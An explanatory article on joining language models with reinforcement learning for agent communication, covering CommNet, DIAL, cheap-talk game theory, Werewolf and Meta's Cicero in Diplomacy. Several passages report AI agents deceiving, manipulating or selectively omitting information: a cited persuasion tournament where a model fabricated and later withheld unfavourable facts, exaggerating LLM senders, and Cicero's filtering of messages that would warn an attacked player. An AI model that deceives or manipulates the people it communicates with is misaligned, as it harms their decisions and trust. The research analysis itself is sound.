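# Combining language models with reinforcement learning for communication between agents

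## What do reinforcement learning and language models each bring to a team of agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs (agents) that act in one environment and affect one another's results. Some of these systems combine two kinds of machine learning. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to read and write messages. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a system's behaviour so that it collects more reward, a number that the designer attaches to good and bad results. When several agents act and learn in the same environment, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

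The best-known early example of the combination is Cicero, a program announced by Meta in 2022 that negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy. Other groups have since built agents for Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, for cooperative tasks in which each agent holds part of the information, and for discussions in which models correct one another's reasoning. These systems combine language models with reinforcement learning in quite different ways, which are easier to understand after seeing what each method can do alone. Researchers first approached communication between agents with reinforcement learning.

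### A junction full of short-sighted cars

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) uses a simulated four-way road junction that is small enough to show the basic parts at once. Up to ten cars at a time cross a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each car has a fixed route and chooses gas or brake at every step. It sees only the block of 3 by 3 cells around it, so it can't see a car coming from the side until that car is almost in its way.

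The team's reward drops by 10 points for each collision. At each step, it also drops by 0.01 points for each car on the grid, multiplied by the number of steps since that car arrived, so cars can't avoid penalties by braking forever. A run lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here it is a neural network that takes in what a car sees and puts out a probability for gas and one for brake. The untrained network drives more or less at random. Training then adjusts its weights after each run: an action that led to more reward than expected becomes more probable, and one that led to less becomes less probable. "Than expected" calls for an estimate, and that is the job of a critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps to judge actions during training. (In the junction experiment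 an extra output of the same network did this.) In symbols, training pushes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\big(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T - b(o_t)\big),$$

where $o_t$ is what the cars see at step $t$, $a_t$ is what they do, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the $r$ terms are the rewards from that step to the end, and $b(o_t)$ is the critic's estimate of their sum.

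All the cars run copies of one network, so each car trains alongside copies of itself. This is a cooperative form of self-play, a term more familiar from chess and Go programs that play against themselves. Training is efficient because every car's experience improves the same weights, but the network learns only what works with its own copies.

### The same task in symbols

The standard formal model for such tasks has a forbidding name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information, "partially observable" that no agent sees everything, and "Markov" that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, extended the model with an explicit set of messages, each with a price, and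 a free "null" message for an agent that sends nothing. In the form that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, use for their survey of the field, one step runs as follows:

1. The world is in some state $s$, and agent $i$ sees its own observation $o_i$.
2. The agent sends a message $m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its internal memory and $f_i$ is usually a neural network.
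3. It receives the messages of some or all of the others and combines them into a summary, $c_i = g_i(\{m_j\})$.
4. It picks an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(o_i, c_i)$.
5. The world moves to a new state with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $a$ stands for all the actions together, and the team collects the reward $R(s, a)$.

At the junction, $s$ is the position and route of every car, $o_i$ is the small block of cells that car $i$ sees, and $a_i$ is gas or brake. The model is purely cooperative because the whole team shares a single reward. Diplomacy and Werewolf need the more general version, in which each player has its own reward.

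*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that even when agents cooperate, and with as few as two of them, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) gives an example with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and a history of ten steps, where the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits.

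Amato points out that when messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty, agents do best by sharing everything they observe at every step. The team can then act as a single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein prove a related theorem: if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than a plain exchange of observations. The theorem stops holding when some messages carry a smaller penalty than others, since a robot might do as well by sending only one coordinate or a distance. Sharing everything is usually impractical, so most work on communication is about what to leave out, when to stay silent and whom to address.

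### Learning to communicate without words

The model does not specify where the message function $f_i$ comes from. One approach is to treat a message as another action and use the reward to learn which messages to send. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calling it RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), and explained why it tends to stall. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from using that message again.

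In one small example, two agents each see a random bit. The first may send one bit to the second, and the second then acts. The team gets +1 or −1 depending on whether the action fits both of the original bits. Before the messages have an agreed meaning, every message the first agent could send has an average reward of exactly zero, so the reward gives no hint about which message to prefer.

Their second method, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), avoids this problem by making the message a real number during training, which passes directly from the speaker's network into the listener's. When the listener acts badly, the error can flow back through that number to the speaker's weights by backpropagation, the usual procedure for working out how each weight contributed to an error. The speaker's corrections therefore depend on what the listener saw and did, and in the two-bit example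 they no longer cancel out. Noise on the channel pushes the numbers into two well-separated groups during training, so the agents can send plain zeros and ones afterwards.

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on an old riddle. Prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch. Any of them may announce that everyone has visited, for a reward of +1 if this is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL with shared weights found it much sooner than RIAL. With four, RIAL agents that each trained a separate network did no better than agents with no switch. The researchers could also interpret the code learned with three prisoners, in which the switch showed, after the second day, whether one or two prisoners had been in the room.

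CommNet, the system that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built for their junction, drops the zeros and ones and keeps the continuous numbers for good. Each car's network holds a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_j$, and each car receives the average of everybody else's:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} h_k,$$

with $J$ the number of cars. With the simplest kind of network, cars that could not communicate failed in 20.6% of runs and cars with CommNet in 2.2%. Cars restricted to discrete symbols failed in 15.8%. The benefit shrinks when the agents can work out more for themselves: with a network that has memory, the silent cars failed in only 9.4% of runs, against 1.6% with CommNet. On a harder map of four linked junctions the rates were 26.9% and 22.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

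*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of codes that agents invent, describes a continuous channel as turning the team into a single large network. This accounts for much of CommNet's success. It also means that the "messages" are more like connections inside a network than messages in the ordinary sense.

CommNet broadcasts everything to every agent, which suits cooperating agents but not competing ones. It also gives all agents the same reward, which makes it hard to determine whether an agent's own action helped (the problem of credit assignment). *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduces IC3Net, which changes both. Each agent gets its own reward and has a gate $g_j$ that multiplies its hidden state by 0 or 1 before the averaging, so the agent sends nothing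 when the gate is 0. Because backpropagation needs smooth quantities and the gate is a yes-or-no choice, IC3Net trains the gate by trial and error from the reward.

Singh and colleagues tested the gate on a grid where predators with limited sight search for a stationary prey. In the competitive version, the predators that reach the prey split its value, so a predator that has arrived loses by guiding others there. The trained predators communicated while searching and stopped once they reached the prey. The prey was also an agent, rewarded for every step before its capture, and it learned to send almost nothing.

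In the same work, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of runs on a medium-difficulty junction with completely blind cars, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. This improvement comes from individual rewards and doesn't show the value of deciding when to speak, because the experimenters fixed the gate open for the junction runs. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticizes the gate as a black box, because only reward shapes it and its decisions to send don't rest on any explicit measure of uncertainty or disagreement.

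### Where the invented codes fell short

By the end of 2018, agents could develop a code from scratch and control its use. The remaining problems were mostly with what people could do with the code afterwards.

To find out what the CommNet cars were sending, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to run the simulation with only two cars and record the vectors whenever one of them braked. Some clusters of vectors matched particular positions on the road. The analysis is decent, but it was done on a toy problem, and nobody could do it live while ten cars were moving.

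The codes also work only between networks that trained together. In the prisoners' riddle, "on" could equally well mean one visitor or two. Either convention works perfectly in self-play, but a partner that has learned the other one will misread every signal. Chen and colleagues find across the literature that codes learned purely from task reward are often tied to one environment, and that people or agents from outside the training group struggle to interpret or reuse them. Researchers in emergent communication, who study invented codes for their own sake, turned to discrete symbols partly to make the codes more legible, but agents that had trained separately often still could not understand each other.

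The learning is also slow. The junction models trained on about 8.6 million episodes, which a simulator can supply but people cannot. Recorded human interactions of the right kind are scarce, so this is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants agents to learn human language this way.

### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

A pretrained language model removes most of these difficulties. It comes with a vocabulary that people and other language models already share, so a message such as "I am coming from the left, please brake" needs no joint training, and a person can check it. The model also has general knowledge, for instance that two cars cannot occupy the same spot, which an RL agent must learn from collisions.

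There is some evidence that language models help with unfamiliar partners. Amato reports a 2025 benchmark by Agashe and colleagues in which language models with no training on the task did about as well as RL agents at Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which everything is visible. The language models' scores did not seem to drop when their partner changed. At Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, they scored about half as much as the strongest RL methods. The comparison was uneven because the language models had written rules and hand-built support that the RL agents lacked. Newer models may also do better. The contrast between the two games is still suggestive, because agents communicate to share information that others can't see.

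A language model is trained to predict text, so it has no built-in objective tied to the team's outcome, and losing a game leaves its weights unchanged. Amato notes that many of the best-known teams of language models neither optimise a return nor learn; their designers fix the pattern of interaction by hand.

A language model's knowledge of the particular environment is also unreliable. It works from a text description, and Chen and colleagues warn that its messages can drift from the actual state of the environment or propose plans that nobody can carry out, with the errors adding up over a long task. Its strategy can also be inconsistent. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce different messages in the same situation, and pretraining does not tie a promise in one turn to the move in the next. This makes it hard for partners to rely on its messages.

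The survey by Chen and colleagues covers literature only up to August 2024, so its picture of how often language models invent facts or contradict themselves is old. A prompt can also state the goal, and stronger models are better at pursuing a stated goal. The first weakness remains, though. If a model's messages sound sensible but keep losing games, a prompt-only system will not change them unless somebody measures the results and feeds them back, as RL does. Better models may not fix badly organised teams either. Amato cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for language-model teams, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The largest share of the failures came from how the systems were organised rather than from the models.

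Chen and colleagues conclude that neither approach is enough alone. Codes learned from reward fit the task but are opaque and hard to reuse, while language is readable and general but only loosely tied to the environment and the goal. They recommend using language models for negotiation, abstraction and high-level planning, and RL for low-level action and consistency over time. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on a reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison of RL, language models and the combination on one task. The two approaches also overlap more than they used to. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods by which language-model agents pass each other internal vectors instead of sentences, much as the CommNet cars did, except that the vectors come from a pretrained model.

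### Four ways to join them

The hybrid systems differ mainly in what the reward is allowed to change and in where the words come from. Four designs cover the ones that matter here:

- In a plan-then-speak design, a planner trained by RL picks the actions and a language model words them, as in Cicero.
- In a propose-then-choose design, a language model proposes several messages or actions and a policy trained by RL picks one. A Werewolf agent that Xu and colleagues described in 2023 works this way.
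- In a reward-tuned design, RL changes the weights of the language model itself. FAMA, also from 2023, trains a team of language models in this way to coordinate through messages in ordinary language.
- In a language-guided design, a language model supplies examples or guidance from which a small RL policy learns to communicate. LangGround (2024) takes its examples from language-model agents that play the same task.

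In the first two designs, the reward doesn't change the language model's weights, so its language stays the same. In the third design, the reward does change the weights, which gives it far more influence over what the agents write but can also cause language drift, the loss of ordinary meaning or grammar. The formal model fits this case with little change. In recent work that Amato describes, the observation $o_i$ is the prompt an agent receives, the action $a_i$ is its complete reply, and the length of the task is the limit on the number of turns.

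Descriptions of these systems sometimes confuse the designs. Cicero's language and policy modules were trained largely separately and are connected by estimates of the players' intentions, as Chen and colleagues explain, but *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Cicero as a system that fine-tunes language models with multi-agent RL, which would put it in the third group.

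## Why should agents talk, and when is a message worth anything?

Connecting a language model to a learning agent is worthwhile only if messages can improve what the agents do. Designers have pursued four purposes, which differ in what the speaker knows or wants, what the listener can do with the message, and whether the two want the same result.

| Motive | What the speaker knows or wants | What the listener can do | Do their interests agree? |
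|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Knows its own plans and preferences; wants good terms | Accept, refuse, make a counter-offer | Partly: both prefer some deal to none, but not the same deal |
| Deception | Knows a fact that would hurt it; wants a false belief in its place | Act on the false belief, or discount the message | No, though the listener may not know this |
| Coordination | Knows something the listener can't see, or what it is about to do | Choose an action that fits | Yes |
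| Epistemic correction | Thinks the listener has a false belief or has reasoned badly | Check the reason and revise the belief | Usually |

Real games mix negotiation, coordination and deception. In Diplomacy, which Cicero plays, a player may negotiate an alliance, coordinate an attack with the new ally and deceive that ally two turns later.

### Two doors

A prize lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The sender knows which door it is, the receiver has to pick one, and both gain 1 if the receiver picks the prize. Without a message the receiver guesses, so each of them expects 0.5. With an honest "left" or "right" that the receiver follows, each gets 1. The message is worth the difference:

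$$V = E[\text{payoff with the message}] - E[\text{payoff without it}] = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

A message's worth depends on what the receiver would have done without it. If the receiver already had good reason to believe, with probability 0.9, that the prize was behind the left door, the same message would add only 0.1 to its chance of finding the prize. Larger tasks show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues report that in benchmarks modelled on Overcooked, the number of messages alone does not predict success, and a few messages at handoffs or after a failure help more than a steady stream.

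Now suppose the sender gains 1 when the receiver *fails*. Let $x$ be the probability that the receiver opens the left door after hearing "left", and $y$ the probability that it opens the left door after hearing "right". If $x$ is larger than $y$, the sender does best to say "right" when the prize is on the left and "left" when it is on the right. But a receiver that understands this will do the opposite of what it hears, which makes $x$ smaller than $y$. Assuming $x$ is smaller than $y$ leads to the same contradiction with the words swapped. The only consistent case is $x = y$, in which the receiver's choice doesn't depend on the message, so it finds the prize half the time and the message is worth 0.

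### Why free messages can still carry information

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. They have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, they bind nobody, and the listener can't verify them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter, because the listener's response affects payoffs, and a misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the speaker too. They call it a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk is worthless because lying carries no direct penalty.

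They illustrate this with a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job when it is low, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. Suppose instead that the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, so her claim carries no information and Rayco chooses the easy job as its best guess.

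This can happen even when their interests are only partly opposed. If Sally has high ability, she and Rayco both want her in the demanding job. But she can't get it by claiming high ability, because she would make the same claim if her ability were low.

Most real cases lie between full agreement and this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can communicate when its interests only partly match the receiver's. In the simplest version of their model, the sender sees a number $\omega$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action $a$. The receiver wants $a$ to equal $\omega$, while the sender wants it to equal $\omega + b$, where $b$ is a bias known to both. Each side's loss is the squared distance between $a$ and the action it wants.

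Exact reports break down here. If the receiver took the reported number at face value, the sender would add $b$ to it. If the receiver subtracted $b$, the sender would add $2b$, and so on without end. A vague message can survive, though. Let the sender say only "low" or "high", with the border at some number $t$. The receiver's best response is the middle of the range it hears about, which is $t/2$ after "low" and $(1+t)/2$ after "high". A sender whose number sits exactly on the border must have no preference between the two words, so its ideal action has to lie halfway between the two responses:

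$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.12, the border between "low" and "high" is at 0.26, and the receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A sender that sees 0.2 would like an action of 0.32. Its only possible lie is "high", which would get it an action 0.31 too high. Saying "low" gets it an action only 0.19 too low, so the sender is honest.

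Smaller biases allow more words. In the general solution, each range is $4b$ longer than the one below it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculate that a workable language can have at most seven ranges at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the border $t$ would be at or below zero, so no informative language is possible.

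Vague talk still helps both agents substantially. At a bias of 0.12, the two-word language cuts the receiver's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.035, and the sender's average loss falls by the same amount. With complete honesty, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose only $b^2$, about 0.014, instead of 0.050. The sender is therefore worse off because it is tempted to exaggerate. It would benefit from committing to the truth in advance, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

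Crawford and Sobel show that under fairly general conditions every equilibrium has this form. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, and the theorem stands.

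### When everyone ignores the message

Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to make her messages depend on her ability, and if they don't depend on it, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of pure cheap talk has one. In the two-door game, it gives each player 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, a sender that starts telling the truth still gets 0.5 if the receiver isn't listening.

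Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, talk can fail because the listener doubts the speaker, but not because the listener can't understand. This is called the rich-language assumption.

Agents that invent a code from scratch, as the RIAL agents did, don't satisfy that assumption and can get stuck babbling. Pretrained language models do satisfy it, which is probably the best theoretical reason for using them in cooperative teams. But a shared vocabulary doesn't make messages credible, so an opponent's claim in fluent English deserves no more belief than the same claim signaled with a flash of light.

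### What learning agents do in practice

The theory describes equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), in a comparison of game theory with RL, notes that an equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about each other as well as be clever. Agents still in training often have wrong beliefs, so whether they reach the equilibria the theory describes is an empirical question.

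Early results suggested that cheap talk, meaning messages that are neither verifiable nor binding, was of little use between rivals. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), self-interested RL agents learned to bargain fairly using messages that were verifiable and binding. Cheap talk helped only "prosocial" agents, which shared their reward.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tests whether competition rules out communication. In its main game, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the experimenters choose the angle between the targets. The targets coincide at zero degrees and lie opposite each other at 180 degrees, where any move towards one is a move away from the other. Using standard learning algorithms, the agents learned to communicate when their interests conflicted only partly, though they passed less information as the conflict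 grew.

The same work distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour for the sender's benefit and at the receiver's expense. A strong reaction to messages is therefore not enough to show useful communication, because the sender may be manipulating the receiver. The experimenters also returned to the 2018 negotiation game and found that cheap talk emerged only if both agents stood to gain from it. In the original game, one agent had the upper hand and little need to talk. After a small change that hid the dominant agent's proposal, competing agents also learned to communicate.

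Learners can even do better than the theory allows. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) had a simple RL algorithm play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds as well as it can. With no bias, the sender learned to send informative messages even when its messages meant nothing at first, and every stable result in the baseline setting captured at least 98% of the possible gain. The sender could still fall short of full honesty, because its random exploration makes the receiver slightly cautious and the sender exaggerates to compensate.

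With a bias, the language never stabilised. Below some threshold the sender reported almost exactly, but for each number it kept drifting towards the message for the next number up, even as the receiver adjusted. Both sides still did better in the simulations than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. However, it is generous to assume that the receiver updates instantly. Slower partners would not, and a person who met such a sender halfway through its drift would misread it.

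Language models not trained on the game behave differently again. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role and told them the bias and the payoffs. The theory predicts vague messages, but the models stated almost exactly the true number plus their bias. By the researchers' measure, they revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium would. These pooled figures exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

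This is hardly honest, because a receiver that takes the number at face value ends up exactly where the sender wants it, although one that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The models were also able to be strategic. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models among them named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. If a model only lacks practice at strategic vagueness, it might well learn it from training that rewards the payoff.

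### Promises and bargains

These senders all talk about facts. In negotiation and coordination, agents also talk about what they will do next, which gives the listener another reason for doubt, because the speaker can still change its plan.

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said by someone who wants to dine with a friend, passes both tests. The speaker gains nothing by sending the friend to the wrong restaurant, and has a reason to go to Eatery 2 once the friend is on the way there.

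A promise can pass one test, that the speaker would want to keep it if it were believed, and fail the other, that the speaker would want it believed only when planning to keep it. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. If Artemis says "I plan to hunt stag" and Calliope believes it, Artemis does better by keeping the promise, getting 9 instead of 8. But Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even when planning to hunt rabbits, because Artemis would then get 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better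 by defecting whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate fails both tests, so in theory it carries no weight.

Bargaining adds a conflict over which agreement to reach. Suppose Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If both announce the opera, they have a deal that neither wants to break. If they announce different places, they have no agreement, although either message would have been credible on its own. More rounds of talk help. Farrell and Rabin cite a proof that, with enough rounds, each player can expect to do at least as well as under the other's favourite agreement.

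These are one-off games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other sources of credibility from the economic literature, including a reliable record, reputation and repeated dealings. A Diplomacy player who will need the same neighbour's help next year has a reason to keep a promise that would not seem credible if the current turn were considered alone.

### The false Seer

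Messages from a known enemy are worthless, but deception can work when the listener can't tell whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy, as in the game Werewolf. An ordinary villager faces, say, six other players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Before anyone speaks, each of the six has a 1/3 chance of being a werewolf. One player then claims to be the Seer, a villager who can learn other players' roles, and accuses a player X.

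Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose that false claimants accuse only innocent players. Then

$$P(\text{X is a werewolf}) = q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0 = q.$$

The accusation should make the villager suspect X more only if $q$ is greater than 1/3, as it is at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.2$, the villager should suspect X less, because the accusation probably came from someone who avoids accusing werewolves.

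The accuser also takes a risk. If only werewolves make false claims, the accuser is a werewolf with probability $1-q$, so the villager should vote against the accuser rather than X when $q < 0.5$. By voting against the more suspicious of the two, the villager picks a werewolf at least half the time, compared with a third of the time with no message. A werewolf's lie can therefore help the villagers if the villager who hears it has a good estimate of $q$.

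That estimate depends on how everyone else plays. If real Seers make such an accusation in 60% of games and werewolves fake one in 30%, $q$ is two thirds and the fake is persuasive. If werewolves fake it as often as Seers make it, $q$ drops to one half and real Seers lose much of their credibility. Deception depends on others using the same words honestly, so a werewolf that learns by reward has to learn how often to lie as well as what to say.

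In one test, making lies easier to catch changed the form of deception more than its amount. *Verification Required* (2026) ran a persuasion tournament between language models. One sender did well in a small environment by fabricating and exaggerating, but lost its advantage in a larger one, where receivers caught fabrications more often. A disclosure rule largely stopped the fabrication, but the sender then left out unfavourable information instead.

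### Correcting a mistake without new evidence

In every example so far, the speaker knows something that the listener doesn't, but epistemic correction can be useful even when both know the same facts. Suppose two villagers have heard the same accusation against X and agree that it is true with probability 0.2. One wants to vote against X, arguing that an accusation must count for something. The other replies that 0.2 is lower than the 1/3 they started with. This reply supplies a step of reasoning that the first villager had missed, without adding any new observation.

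The standard models don't account for the value of a reply that states a conclusion from evidence both agents already have. Perfectly rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting beliefs would gain nothing from such a reply, because both would have reached the conclusion already. The reply is useful only because real reasoners, including language models, may reason badly about the observations they share and don't see everything that follows from what they know.

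A speaker can also convince a listener who doesn't trust them by giving a good argument that the listener can check. The first villager can check the arithmetic, whereas Rayco can't look inside Sally to check her ability.

The value of discussion depends on how well the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose one agent answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time and another 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right in 88% of cases, since both fail in only $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$. If they always recognise the correct argument when they hear it, discussion raises both to 88%. If they can't tell and settle disagreements by a coin toss, they get 65%, which is worse than the better agent does alone. Copies of one model that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. An agent rewarded for winning the argument, whatever the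 right answer is, also has an incentive to persuade the other even when it is wrong. Training models to discuss therefore has to improve how well they judge arguments at least as much as how well they make them.

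## How does Cicero link its negotiation in Diplomacy to its plans?

In Diplomacy, seven players each lead a European power in the years around the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, who rely on each other's promises even though the rules don't enforce them. Then everyone submits orders at the same moment, one for each army and fleet they control.

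Players negotiate because a unit can rarely advance far alone. When two units of equal strength contest a region, neither can enter. An attack needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Austria might ask Italy to support an army moving into Bohemia, for example, and offer help elsewhere in return. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, but most games end sooner, by agreement or at a fixed date. Under the scoring rule in Cicero's games, each player's share of the score is then proportional to the square of their number of centres. The average share among the seven players is 14.3%.

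### Why self-play alone fails

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, that this guarantee disappears when players need allies. Agents that train only with copies of themselves may settle on arbitrary conventions that people don't share, and more computing power doesn't solve this problem.

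One of Meta's self-play algorithms, which played without language, was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because its moves didn't fit what potential allies expected. When self-play includes messages, the language also tends to drift into something unreadable.

Cicero's developers started with 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with about 12.9 million messages in all. Cicero uses the games to learn how people write and to keep its planning close to how people play.

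### One turn, from forecast to message

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria. It has asked Italy to support a move into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. Before replying, Cicero needs to predict what every player will do. A neural network trained on human games uses the board, the recent moves and Cicero's own conversations to assign probabilities to sets of orders. There are too many possible sets to consider them all, so the planner keeps 35 for each player.

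The planner then adjusts these probabilities for self-interest, since a player may well break a promise that goes against their interests. It works on one pair at a time, first Cicero and Italy, then Cicero and Russia, because France shouldn't be able to react to a secret that only Austria and Italy share (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement). But other players may also have agreements that Cicero can't see, such as a joint attack by Germany and France. The planner therefore draws 1,000 combinations of the others' orders and gives more weight to those in which the moves fit together the way coordinated moves usually do. Cicero's plan is, roughly, the set of orders with the highest expected score against this mixture.

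Cicero passes its plan to the language model as an intent, which lists planned actions for both the speaker and the listener. Cicero's half is the orders it currently plans to play. For Italy's half, the planner considers orders that Italy is fairly likely to play and that a person might plausibly bring up in this conversation, and picks the one that is best for Cicero. For example, if Italy might either support Austria or stay put, the intent has Italy supporting Austria, and Cicero asks for that support. An intent also contains a short forecast of later turns, with moves chosen by a network that imitates people rather than by the planner.

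The dialogue model writes candidate messages from the intent, and a series of filters throws many of them out:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The team trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones, for example a message in which a program had replaced "Paris" with "Picardy". In league games they rejected about 53% of candidates.
- A second check compares the probability of Cicero's planned orders before and after the message. If the message makes those orders look less likely, it probably contradicts the plan, and Cicero drops it. In testing, this caught 65% of contradictory messages while also discarding 24% of the others. The test set held only 20 contradictions, so the first figure is rough.
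- A third filter estimates what the recipient would do after reading each message. This matters most when Cicero is about to attack, because an honest message would warn the victim. When eight sampled messages differ enough in their expected results, Cicero discards the worst three.
- Simple rules block repetition, insults and about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "internet", because people chat about matters on which Cicero has no information.

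Cicero plans before it speaks, then sends a message that passes its filters. It recomputes its plan after each message it sends or receives, so the intent behind a reply to Italy may differ from the intent behind the first request. When the talks end, Cicero plays its latest plan.

### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is very small by 2026 standards. The team started with a model pretrained on internet text and trained it to predict the next message in human games from the conversation, the board, recent moves and the writer's rating. During play, they always set the rating input to the top value so that the model would imitate the better players.

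A model trained this way can imitate messages, but it doesn't learn to base them on a plan. To learn that, it needs examples that pair each message with the plan behind it, and the transcripts don't record plans. The orders a player finally submitted are a poor substitute, because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. These pairs would often match "I'll support you" with an attack, so a model trained on them would learn to give the plan little weight when writing messages.

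The team trained a second network, the intent model, to infer which orders a conversation points to. They trained it only on a "truthful" subset of the games. To find lies, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the following turn, then removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

The intent model then labelled every message in the dialogue data. Its input ended at that message, so later changes of mind couldn't affect the label. The team also added an invented line from each side, "I've entered those orders", to signal that they had reached an agreement. On 194 messages the researchers labelled by hand, a basic version of the intent model recovered the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised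 it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

The dialogue model's training data still contained lies, but their labels changed. A false offer of support was now paired with the orders that would have made it true, so the model learned to write messages that match the intent it receives, regardless of what the original writer planned to do.

To see whether this helped, two expert players on the team judged unfiltered messages for 126 positions without knowing which version had produced them.

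| Information the dialogue model receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intents (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Grounding in the game state does the most to prevent messages about impossible moves, and intents do the most to keep messages consistent with the plan. The sample is small, and the same experts chose positions they found interesting, but the differences are large enough to be credible.

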